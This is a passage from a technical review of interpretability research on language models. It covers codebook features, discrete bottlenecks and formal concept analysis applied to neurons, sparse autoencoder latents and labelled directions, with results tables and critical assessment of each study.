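*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) puts a discrete code inside the network, whereas an autoencoder describes activations that the network computes without the autoencoder. At each attention head or MLP block (the two main parts of a transformer layer), the method compares the output with a codebook, which is a list of learned vectors. It then replaces the output with the sum of the k vectors that have the highest cosine similarity to it. The chosen vectors are added without weights, and the same vectors serve as encoder and dictionary.

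They fine-tune the whole network to predict the next token through these codebooks, with an extra loss that keeps each sum close to the output it replaces. The rest of the network receives only the sum, so the code is part of the model's computation. Any information the codebook doesn't capture is therefore removed from that output, whereas an SAE can reconstruct an activation well and still miss something the network uses.

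The cost is some accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models on Wikipedia articles, with 10,000 vectors in each ordinary codebook:

| Language model | Codebooks | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | none | 50.5% |
| 410 million parameters | attention heads, k = 8 | 46.7% |
| 410 million parameters | attention heads, k = 64 | 48.4% |
| 410 million parameters | MLP blocks, k = 100 | 42.5% |
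| 410 million parameters | MLP blocks in 16 groups, k = 64 | 48.5% |
| 160 million parameters | none | 46.8% |

The model that Tamkin and colleagues analysed in most detail has codebooks on its attention heads with k = 8, and it predicts about as well as an ordinary model less than half its size. Its MLP blocks still output continuous values, so only part of its computation is discrete. Choosing 8 of a codebook's 10,000 vectors can convey 91 bits. They compare this with 4,096 bits for a 1,024-dimensional vector at 4 bits per number, but a single head in this model outputs only 64 numbers, or 256 bits at that precision.

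Fine-tuning also changes the network that the codes describe. Tamkin and colleagues tested how much the original network had to change by freezing it and training only the codebooks. Accuracy on the Wikipedia articles fell from 46.2 to 31.2 percent, and to 28.4 percent when the codebooks were trained only to reconstruct activations. So the original activations did not fit this discrete form well, and the network had to adapt. The test is severe because it puts a codebook on every head in all 24 layers, and errors can build up across layers. A continuous SAE on every head might also do badly.

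### What the codes represent and control

Tamkin and colleagues first tried codebooks on a task with known features. A small transformer had to predict sequences of two-digit numbers, in which each of 100 numbers, or states, could be followed by any of ten others. With k = 1 at every attention head and MLP block, they found codes for single states and for a state followed by a particular digit. The state codes identified their states with an average precision of 97.1 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for the best neuron at the same recall. When they replaced one state's MLP codes with another's, the model's predictions nearly matched those for the new state.

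This is good causal evidence, and each MLP layer had only 128 neurons for hundreds of features. But only one state is present at a time, so a separate vector for each state works well, and the test doesn't show whether codebooks can separate several features that occur together. The discrete model also produced valid transitions only 63.7 percent of the time, compared with 96.8 percent without codebooks. Increasing k to 128 raised this to 95.8 percent.

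In the language models, Tamkin and colleagues found codes for months, names beginning with B, fighting and many other things. Codes again classified simple text patterns more precisely than neurons, by over 30 percent on average. However, they wrote the patterns after choosing codes that looked interpretable, which favours the codes. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) also notes that they judged interpretability mainly qualitatively. They did not compare the codes with SAEs, which other researchers were developing at the same time.

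To steer the Wikipedia model toward a topic, Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that were on for more than half the tokens in texts about that topic. They then switched these codes on at every token while the model generated new text. In each affected head, they replaced either one or all of the eight codes with the topic code.

| Topic | Texts mentioning it without steering | One code replaced | All codes replaced |
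|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Movie | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Song | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The codes clearly influence the topic, and a user doesn't have to choose a steering strength. But the measure is crude, because it only checks for words such as "player" or "film" and doesn't penalize nonsense. Replacing all eight codes also removes whatever else those heads represented.

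Tamkin and colleagues call their view "features as points", in contrast to the SAE's features as directions. They argue that a network could use different distances along one direction to represent different things. For example, three later units with scores x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7 would each have the highest score in a different range of x: below 1, between 1 and 2, and above 2. An SAE might give this direction a single latent, while a discrete method could give each range its own code. They also acknowledge that, conversely, a discrete method may need several codes for a graded property such as sentiment.

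### Later discrete bottlenecks

Several later methods assign one code to each token. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) keeps the language model frozen, matches each encoded activation to its nearest codebook vector and trains a decoder to reconstruct the activation. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses codes from one layer to reconstruct a later layer's activations. Its codes reflect context, as when the word "entertainment" received one code in a negative film review and another in a positive one. At least 91 percent of the tokens with each of these codes came from reviews with the matching sentiment.

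This example also shows the limits of using a single code, since neither code stands for entertainment in general. Each code has to represent a whole combination of properties, so ten independent yes-or-no properties would need 1,024 codes. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) avoids this growth by cutting each vector into segments with separate codebooks. With S segments and N entries in each codebook, it can represent N^S combinations using N × S entries. But the segments follow the vector's axes, so a feature whose direction crosses several segments would be split among them.

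*TRACE* (2026) reuses the cross-layer codes to detect and edit harmful text. Its training pushes harmful and safe responses toward different groups of codes, so a code's link to harm partly reflects the labels rather than the model alone. *Dynamic Latent Routing* (2026) selects one code for each chunk of text and adds its vector to the existing activations. Those activations keep their graded values, so the codes describe only the added part.

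Built-in features can give control over a model even if they aren't binary. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a bottleneck that breaks each output score into contributions from at most 160 concepts, whose activations can vary in size. Training the model to respond when researchers inject a concept improved every measure on a steering benchmark and left general performance mostly unchanged.

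Other researchers make the network's operations discrete to extract a readable program. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, train a "Discrete Transformer" whose choices become steadily more definite. It performs about as well as an earlier method based on recurrent networks on the discrete tasks both can handle. It also works on tasks with continuous intermediate values. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) reports that a related design loses accuracy when an attention head, which can average several input variables during training, is restricted to one. This happened both when the researchers extracted choices from a fixed model and when they continued training towards discrete choices.

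*AnyBottle* (2026) compares on/off and graded concepts in image classifiers that must base their decisions on a small set of concepts. The graded version needed fewer concepts on every dataset. On most datasets, it also matched the original classifier's accuracy and kept concepts consistent across image patches at least as well as the on/off version. These classifiers are very different from language models, but the result fits the multi-bit experiment, where allowing more levels of strength reduced both the error and the number of active latents.

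## Concept lattices built from model activations

FCA takes a table of zeros and ones as input, so researchers applying it to a network must first choose what the columns represent. So far they have used neurons, SAE latents and directions fitted to labels. This choice largely determines what they can learn from the lattice about the network's features.

### Lattices of neurons

The idea is older than SAEs for language models. Endres and Földiák (2008), in *Interpreting the Neural Code with Formal Concept Analysis*, applied FCA to recordings from STSa, a high-level visual area of the cortex. They treated the stimuli as objects and the neurons as attributes, and used a Bayesian method to decide which neurons counted as responding to each stimulus. They report signs of a product-of-experts code, in which each neuron broadly constrains what the stimulus could be and several neurons together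 narrow it down. Endres, Foldiak and Priss (2009), in *An application of formal concept analysis to semantic neural decoding*, also describe signs of a hierarchical representation of faces, and varied the scaling of the attributes to check that the patterns were robust.

Hirth and Hanika (2022), in *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, build an on/off table from the last hidden layer of image classifiers. Each image has a row, and each neuron supplies two attributes, "above the threshold" and "not above the threshold". They threshold the output weights in the same way, which gives one row per class. If the table keeps the information the network uses to classify images, the class whose row is closest to an image's row should be the class the network predicts.

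Results varied widely across 24 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Predictions from the on/off rows matched the network's own for 96 percent of images with EfficientNet-B7 and 55 percent with VGG16, but for almost none with DenseNet201 and ResNet152V2. With the original activation values, agreement was at least 94 percent for all four, so thresholding caused the failures. The worst results came from networks that end in a ReLU. Their activations are never negative, so zero is a poor threshold if most neurons are at least slightly active on most images.

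Hirth and Hanika had much more success with five fruit classifiers whose last layers use tanh, a function with outputs between −1 and 1. Agreement was at least 96 percent. Thresholding still made cherry and plum identical in one network and two kinds of apple identical in another.

They also found that a decision tree classified fruit with 86 to 98 percent accuracy from the on/off values and at most 2 percent from the real values. The gap more likely comes from how the tree was trained than from an advantage of discrete features. A tree can split every real value at zero and reproduce the on/off tree, so the real values contain at least as much information.

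### The closure of a human concept

Zhang and colleagues use SAE latents as the columns. They treat a human concept as the set of inputs it applies to, so "starts with s" is the set of tokens that start with s. To see whether an SAE can express the concept, they find every latent that is on for all of those tokens, and then every token on which all of those latents are on. This second set of tokens is the concept's closure. It always includes the original tokens, and it includes no others if some combination of latents is jointly on for exactly the original tokens.

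Suppose the only words are "sand", "stone", "ask" and "best". One latent fires on "sand", "stone" and "ask", and another fires on "stone" and "best". Only the first latent fires on both words that start with s, so the closure of "starts with s" is all the words that latent fires on, including "ask". The SAE therefore can't express "starts with s" exactly. It can express "stone", because no other word activates both latents.

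The example also shows why Zhang and colleagues regard polysemanticity as relative to a vocabulary. The first latent looks polysemantic to someone who sorts words by first letter, but it has a single meaning for someone who has the concept "s is one of the first two letters".

### Which concepts latents can separate

A latent in a ReLU SAE fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Zhang and colleagues work out which concepts an SAE could represent if its encoder weights could take any values. Let C be the inputs in the concept, D all the other inputs, and conv(C) the smallest convex region containing C. For a finite set of inputs, their two theorems reduce to these conditions:

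- One latent can separate C from D exactly when conv(C) and conv(D) do not overlap.
- An intersection of several latents can separate C from D exactly when no input in D lies inside conv(C).

For example, suppose three inputs lie at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line. A latent that fires above 1.5 and another that fires below 2.5 together isolate the input at 2, which no single latent can do. No intersection of latents can isolate the inputs at 1 and 3, because any latent that fires on both also fires at 2.

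The general proof uses the same idea. Before the ReLU, a latent's score at a weighted average of points is the weighted average of its scores at those points. A latent that is on for all of C is therefore on throughout conv(C), and so is any intersection of such latents. For each input outside conv(C), a flat boundary separates that input from all of conv(C), so one latent per excluded input is always enough.

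The theorems establish what an encoder could do, which may be far from what training produces. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on 768-dimensional activations for ten classes of photographs. A linear classifier separated the classes almost perfectly on the data it was fitted to, with an average F1 of about 0.998. The best combinations of latents reached 0.897 in TopK SAEs and 0.752 in ReLU SAEs. The comparison favours the linear classifier, which learned from the labels, but it shows that the SAEs scored lower because they had not learned the necessary boundaries, not because the geometry of the activations prevented it.

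A stricter version of the problem also requires the latents to exclude activations that never occur in the data. The error for a smooth convex region in r dimensions then shrinks at least as fast as m^(−2/(r−1)) with m latents. Doubling the number of latents cuts this bound to a quarter in two dimensions, but halving the bound in 768 dimensions would take about 10¹¹⁵ times as many latents. An intersection that fits the data well may therefore still include large regions that contain no data, where nobody knows what it means.

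### Synthetic clusters and an unseen fish

To illustrate the theorems, Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs with 16 latents on eight clusters of points in a plane. They ranked the latents by how well each matched a cluster and intersected the best ones. For a cluster surrounded by others, the F1 of a ReLU SAE rose from 0.405 with one latent to 0.887 with seven. The F1 of a TopK SAE rose from 0.441 with one latent to 0.958 with three.

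These figures are for one cluster and the best of ten random seeds, and the results varied substantially with the seed. On average, nine of the ReLU SAE's 16 latents were active for each point, a far larger fraction than in an SAE on a language model. The experiment shows that latents that match no concept individually can match one together, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

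In a more realistic test on the photographs, a single TopK latent matched the tench, a kind of fish, with an F1 of 0.98. When the SAE was trained without any tench photographs, the best combination of latents still reached 0.80. Latents learned from other classes can therefore together detect much of a concept that has no latent of its own. The tench is a favourable case, though, because it was the easiest of the ten classes to separate linearly.

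Intersections matter less for TopK SAEs than the theorems might suggest. Of the 15 concepts tested (ten photograph classes and five star ratings for reviews), 13 were best matched in ReLU SAEs by several latents together. But for 12 of the 15, the best score from either type of SAE came from a single TopK latent. Because latents compete for the k places, a TopK latent has extra boundaries and can fit a region that would otherwise require an intersection.

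The lattice can also contain a hierarchy that isn't in the data. In a second synthetic dataset, the clusters overlapped but none was a special case of another. Yet the closures of inner clusters contained 92 to 95 percent of their neighbours further out, compared with 70 to 73 percent in the opposite direction. Half-spaces would be expected to produce this asymmetry, because a half-space that includes a point near the middle often extends outwards without limit. An order between two latents' firing patterns is therefore weak evidence that one concept is more general than the other.

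### The 70 percent rule

For their language-model study, Zhang and colleagues used 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, half ReLU and half TopK, each with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. The objects were the 168,964 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary made up only of English letters, with or without a leading space. They showed the model each token after two examples of the first-letter task that Chanin and colleagues used to study absorption, and recorded the activation at layer 12.

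Strict formal concept analysis hardly works on such data, because a latent rarely fires on every token in a large concept. In 96 percent of nested concept pairs, the larger concept had no usable latents, so it ended up at the top of the lattice, grouped with every other token.

They therefore say that a latent covers a concept if it fires on at least 70 percent of the concept's training tokens. The concept's node, meaning its place in the lattice, is the covering latent that fires on the fewest tokens. A concept has no node if no latent covers it, or if that latent fires on more than half of all tokens. They relax inclusion in the same way, so one set counts as included in another if at least 70 percent of the first set's tokens are in the second.

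By default, a node in this study is a single latent. Intersecting all the covering latents, as FCA normally would, often leaves out many of the concept's tokens. If three latents each cover 80 percent of a letter's tokens but miss different ones, their intersection may cover only 40 percent. With intersections, 99 percent of letters in the ReLU SAEs and 84 percent in the TopK SAEs had nodes that held less than 70 percent of the letter's tokens.

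The relaxed rule is also not transitive, so it does not define an order, as a lattice requires. Suppose 70 of the 100 tokens in set A are also in set B, which has 1,000 tokens, and 700 of B's tokens are in set C. Under the relaxed rule, A lies in B and B lies in C. But the 70 tokens that A shares with B could all be among the 300 tokens of B outside C, in which case A and C may have no tokens in common. The theorems about concept lattices therefore do not carry over to such relations, and Zhang and colleagues describe their results as counts of overlaps between sets of tokens.

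### Letters and their nearest latents

Only 5 percent of the 936 pairs of an SAE and a letter had a node that matched the letter, meaning that the latent covered the letter and at least 70 percent of the latent's tokens began with it. Most often, in 55 percent of pairs, the node contained nearly all of the letter's tokens but was 2.7 times as large as the letter's token set. The node for b, for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Choosing the latent with the best F1 instead of the smallest covering latent gave the same 5 percent.

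The extra tokens in each letter's node included 25 to 90 percent of the tokens with that letter in second place, compared with 3 to 27 percent of the tokens with the letter in neither of the first two places. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the SAEs learned something close to "the letter is near the start". The model contains the human concept in some form, since a linear classifier identified the first letter from the same activations with 96 percent accuracy.

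They also had a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, write a short rule for each node. The rule for node b had an F1 of 0.93 on a sample of held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The sample contained a fixed number of tokens from each group, so an overly broad rule lost little F1. The balanced tests that Quirke and colleagues used to compare binary and continuous latents have the same weakness.

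### Nested concepts rarely stay nested

Every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". If the SAE copied this hierarchy, the node for "st" would lie inside the node for "s" and be clearly smaller. Zhang and colleagues tested 1,614 nested pairs in each of the 36 SAEs, or 58,104 in total:

| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| smaller concept's node strictly inside the larger one's | 0.8% |
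| both concepts have the same node | 39.4% |
| neither node inside the other | 29.3% |
| larger concept has no node | 30.1% |
| order reversed | 0.4% |

The 0.8 percent figure makes the SAEs look worse than they are. About two thirds of the pairs compare a three-letter prefix with a two-letter one, such as "str" with "st", and an SAE gains little from giving each prefix its own latent. When the smaller concept has no latent of its own, it usually falls into the larger one's node, which preserves the order and loses only the distinction between the two. When the larger concept had a node, the smaller one lay in it in 78 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the kind of concept.

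The pairs in which neither node contains the other are more informative. A two-letter prefix and its first letter formed such a pair 27 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 percent when the prefix was replaced with a random set of equally many tokens from the same letter. This happens because a token that starts with "tw" has both t and w near the start, so the latents for both letters tend to fire on it. Each prefix therefore has two parents, unlike in human spelling categories, which form a tree. In one SAE the latent for w was smaller, and "tw" ended up under w instead of t.

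Word lists for meaningful categories had the same problem. Weekdays had their own latents, but the nodes for word lists like this one lay outside the node for their broader group, such as "time", in 60 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent for random subsets. Word lists also had the highest share of truly nested nodes, at 12 percent.

Starting from the latents gives a better result. For each latent, Zhang and colleagues looked for other latents that fired on at least 70 percent of its tokens, and chose the one that fired on the fewest tokens overall. If this upper latent fired on less than 1 percent of all tokens, it usually represented a broader category of the same kind. For example, the latents for Reuters and CNN both lay under one for news media. In a sample of 40 such pairs, 70 percent passed a test based on written rules. But 87 percent of the latents with an upper latent had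 one that fired on more than 10 percent of all tokens, and only 3 percent of those pairs passed. Most of the order in the lattice therefore has no obvious meaning, but how often the upper latent fires helps identify the parts that do.

### Intersections of latents as features

Researchers normally describe each SAE latent separately. Formal concept analysis (FCA) also considers the sets of tokens on which two or more latents fire together, which could correspond to features that no single latent represents. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 pairs of latents that fired together at least five times as often as expected by chance. The set of tokens on which both latents fired was almost never the same as the set for an existing latent. For 37 of the 120 pairs (31 percent), a short written rule described the shared set with an F1 above 0.7.

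A language model classified 14 of these 37 as plain conjunctions. For example, one latent fired on names from the ancient world, such as "Mesopotamia" and "Hadrian", another fired on words for outdated things, such as "archaic" and "vintage", and both fired on "ancient", "fossil" and "antiquity". In 16 other cases, the intersection captured only part of what the latents had in common. For the remaining seven, the model identified nothing in common between the latents. In one of these, a latent for forms of "add" and a latent for verbs of arranging and sorting both fired on verbs such as "add", "insert" and "delete". The rule for this intersection had an F1 of 0.94.

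Tokens on which one latent fired without the other were much harder to describe. Rules succeeded for only 1 to 4 percent of these set differences, which suggests that the tokens two latents share are usually typical of both, while the rest are miscellaneous.

The 31 percent may not hold for intersections in general. An SAE with 65,536 latents has over two billion pairs, and these 120 were chosen because they fired together unusually often. Even so, six had no describable pattern, including pairs that fired together 18 times as often as chance. The scores also came from samples that favour broad rules. When Zhang and colleagues compared each of the 37 successful rules with its intersection more widely, the average F1 was only 0.39, mainly because the rules accepted many tokens outside the intersection.

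Conjunctions that people choose in advance are a harder test. No single latent represented "has a leading space and a capital letter" well. The intersection of the nodes for the two properties had an F1 above 0.7 in 36 percent of the SAEs. The share fell to 7 percent for a letter combined with a leading space or a capital, and to almost zero for two-letter prefixes. An intersection depends on the quality of the latents that form it, and most letters lacked a good latent.

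Intersections are still attractive in principle because they allow many possible descriptions, about 8.4 million with 4,096 latents and at most two per concept. In a TopK SAE, however, an intersection of more than k latents is always empty, and many smaller ones will also be empty or meaningless.

### Absorption as overlap

Absorption usually means that a specific latent fires in place of a general one, as when a latent for "short" fires instead of the latent for "starts with S". Zhang and colleagues propose that in cases of absorption, the two latents often represent overlapping concepts, neither of which is a special case of the other.

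The clearest example comes from a TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents, 40 of them active at a time. Its latent for tokens that start with s missed 682 such tokens in the test set. One other latent absorbed 306 of these. That latent fired on "stasis" and "STOR", but also on "estanding", "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56 percent of the tokens it fired on started with s. It seems to represent the letters "st" anywhere in a token. On tokens where both concepts apply, the SAE activates the more specific latent and leaves the other one off.

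Across all the SAEs, 7,067 absorbing latents were found. None lay below its parent, the main latent for the letter, and in 99.99 percent of cases neither latent's firing pattern contained the other's. Ordinary absorption can produce the same result, so it isn't decisive. When a latent for "short" absorbs the S feature, the S latent stops firing on "short", so its firing pattern can't contain that of the "short" latent. The two latents are then unordered in the lattice even though every occurrence of "short" starts with S.

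About half of the tokens that the absorbing latents fired on did not start with the letter, which is better evidence for overlap. Many of these latents stood for a word and its translations, which can begin with different letters, as "love" and "amor" do. Absorption was also spread across many latents, each accounting for about 1 percent of the tokens that the letter's main latent missed. The finding may be specific to spelling, because a latent for labradors should fire almost only on dogs.

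How many latents are active changes which relation the lattice shows. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a letter's main latent was on when a latent for part of the letter was on:

| Active latents | Main latent on when the specific one is | Letters the main latent mostly covers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 0.3 |
| 160 | 91% | 1.0 |
| 640 | 99% | 8.9 |

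With 40 active latents, the specific latent often fires instead of the general one. With 160, the two usually fire together, as a hierarchy requires. With 640, the "general" latent fires on most tokens of about nine letters and no longer has such a simple meaning. A lattice built from an SAE's support can therefore show that labradors are dogs only if both latents fire together, which depends on how many active latents the researcher chose to allow.

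The encoder often computes the missing information but doesn't use it. In TopK SAEs with 20 active latents, the main latent's score was positive on 85 to 96 percent of the tokens where only a specific latent fired, but it was dropped because other latents scored higher. With at least 80 active latents, its median rank on such tokens was between 500 and 2,900, far below the cutoff.

FCA contributed little to the study of absorption. The usual measure of absorption had a correlation of 0.975 with a simple count of the tokens on which a specific latent fires and the general ones do not. This count needs the on/off table and the letter labels, but no lattice or linear classifier. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the lattice identifies absorption no better than such simple overlaps. They also note that they studied isolated tokens, so only features of spelling and word meaning could appear.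 They added some of the analyses after seeing their first results, which they also acknowledge.

### The Lattice Representation Hypothesis

Columns can also come from labels. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) represents an attribute such as "can fly" by a direction and a threshold. A word has the attribute if its activation's projection onto the direction exceeds the threshold. Several attributes together define an intersection of half-spaces, much like an intersection of ReLU latents. Xiong hypothesizes that language models encode a lattice of concepts in this way.

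To test it, Xiong took words for animals, plants, food, events and cognition from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. GPT-4o proposed the attributes and decided which words had them. The table for animals had 7,342 rows and 100 columns. The direction for each attribute was

d = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for words with and without the attribute, Σ₊ and Σ₋ describe how activations vary within each group, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The threshold lies halfway between the two groups' average positions along d.

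The directions predicted the table fairly well. The best F1 was 83.2 percent, for animals and plants in Gemma-7B, while random directions scored between 45 and 50 percent. Scores for events and cognition were lower, at 70 to 75 percent. Xiong then used the attributes to predict which concepts were special cases of others in WordNet. The best F1 was 77.1 percent, for animals in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 66.7 percent for a simpler method based on averages.

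The paper's central theorem is that such directions and thresholds produce a complete lattice. Every 0/1 table produces one, even a table filled in by coin flips, and Xiong says in the proof that the statement is a standard result in FCA once the table is fixed. The theorem would also hold for random directions in an untrained network, so it provides no evidence about language models.

The experiments provide some evidence for a narrower claim. The directions were fitted to GPT-4o's labels, so their success shows that the activations contain enough information for a linear classifier to predict another model's judgements about words. Many earlier studies have found attributes that a linear classifier can read from activations. The results don't show that the network divides animals by these 100 attributes, or that it uses thresholds. A control with random weights, like the one Heap and colleagues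 used for SAEs, would show how much of this success comes from the network's training.

Even with an F1 of 83 percent, the table produces a highly inaccurate strict lattice. For example, if each of ten attributes had an 85 percent chance of being recognized in an animal that has all ten, and the errors were independent, all ten would be recognized in only about 20 percent of such animals.

Xiong avoids this problem by replacing the strict order with a graded score. Each concept has a profile of how far its words reach along each attribute direction, scaled to length 1. The score for "A is a kind of B" is a weighted average of σ(A's value for m) over the attributes m, where σ is the sigmoid function and attributes that are strong in B count more. With 100 attributes, a typical profile value has a magnitude of about 0.1. As the paper defines it, the score then always lies between about 0.47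 and 0.53, even when a concept is compared with itself. The score may still rank pairs usefully, but it measures similarity and emphasis rather than defining an order in which every concept is contained in itself.

The paper's examples of combined concepts also depart from FCA. In FCA, the meet of two concepts, the most general concept below both, should have all the attributes of each. For the meet of horse and zebra, the top terms were horse, pony, stallion and mare, none of which is a zebra. This may be partly because the scoring formula gives the meet the smaller of the two concepts' values for each attribute, which selects the attributes they share. In FCA, shared attributes define the join, the most specific concept above both.

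In an earlier paper, *From Tokens to Lattices*, Xiong and Staab (2025) derived lattices from BERT's predictions instead of its activations. They prompted BERT with sentences that had missing words, such as "The … is an animal that can …", and used the probabilities of the possible words to fill in a table of animals and behaviours. They used similar sentences to fill in tables of regions and their official languages, and of diseases and symptoms. The best F1 for assigning objects to formal concepts was 0.71 for regions and 0.65 for animals.

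One formal concept grouped the regions where both German and French are official languages, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. FCA found this group without anyone defining it beforehand, which is an attraction of the method. But Xiong and Staab chose the regions and languages, and the result describes the factual knowledge in BERT without showing which features represent it.

### What FCA adds to an SAE

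| Study | Objects | Attributes | Source of the attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endres and Földiák | visual stimuli | neurons in the cortex | recordings |
| Hirth and Hanika | images and classes | neurons above or below a threshold | the network's last hidden layer |
| Zhang and colleagues | tokens, images or sentences | latents | a trained SAE |
| Xiong | words | directions with thresholds | labels from GPT-4o |
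| Xiong and Staab | regions, animals, diseases | languages, behaviours, symptoms | lists chosen by researchers |

In all of these studies, FCA organizes existing attributes. Its formal concepts can only be combinations of those attributes, so it does not find new directions in activation space. If no SAE latent has a boundary between dogs and wolves, no operation on the lattice can create one. Hirth and Hanika come closest to using FCA alone, since they build the table without an SAE or labels, but they use the neurons as they are, so their attributes are polysemantic too.

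Labels can also shape the network itself, as in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (2026), where a lattice built from labelled classes and attributes guides the training of a network's intermediate layers. A lattice found in such a network would partly reflect those labels.

FCA therefore does not yet compete with SAEs the way binary codes do, but it could help someone who already has an SAE to name intersections and see which latents contain others.

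None of these studies tests a lattice node by intervention. Hirth and Hanika check whether a simpler classifier built from the table agrees with the network, which tests prediction. Xiong suggests steering a model towards the meet or join of two concepts but does not try it.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether the network treats the intersection of two latents as a feature of its own. On tokens such as "insert", where the latents for "add" and for sorting verbs are both on, a researcher could switch off each latent separately and then both together. If the intersection is a feature, the effect of switching off both on the network's predictions should differ from the sum of the two separate effects. Later layers are nonlinear, so almost any pair would show some difference. The researcher would need to compare it with the difference for other pairs that fire together equally often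 and equally strongly, but whose intersections have no clear meaning.
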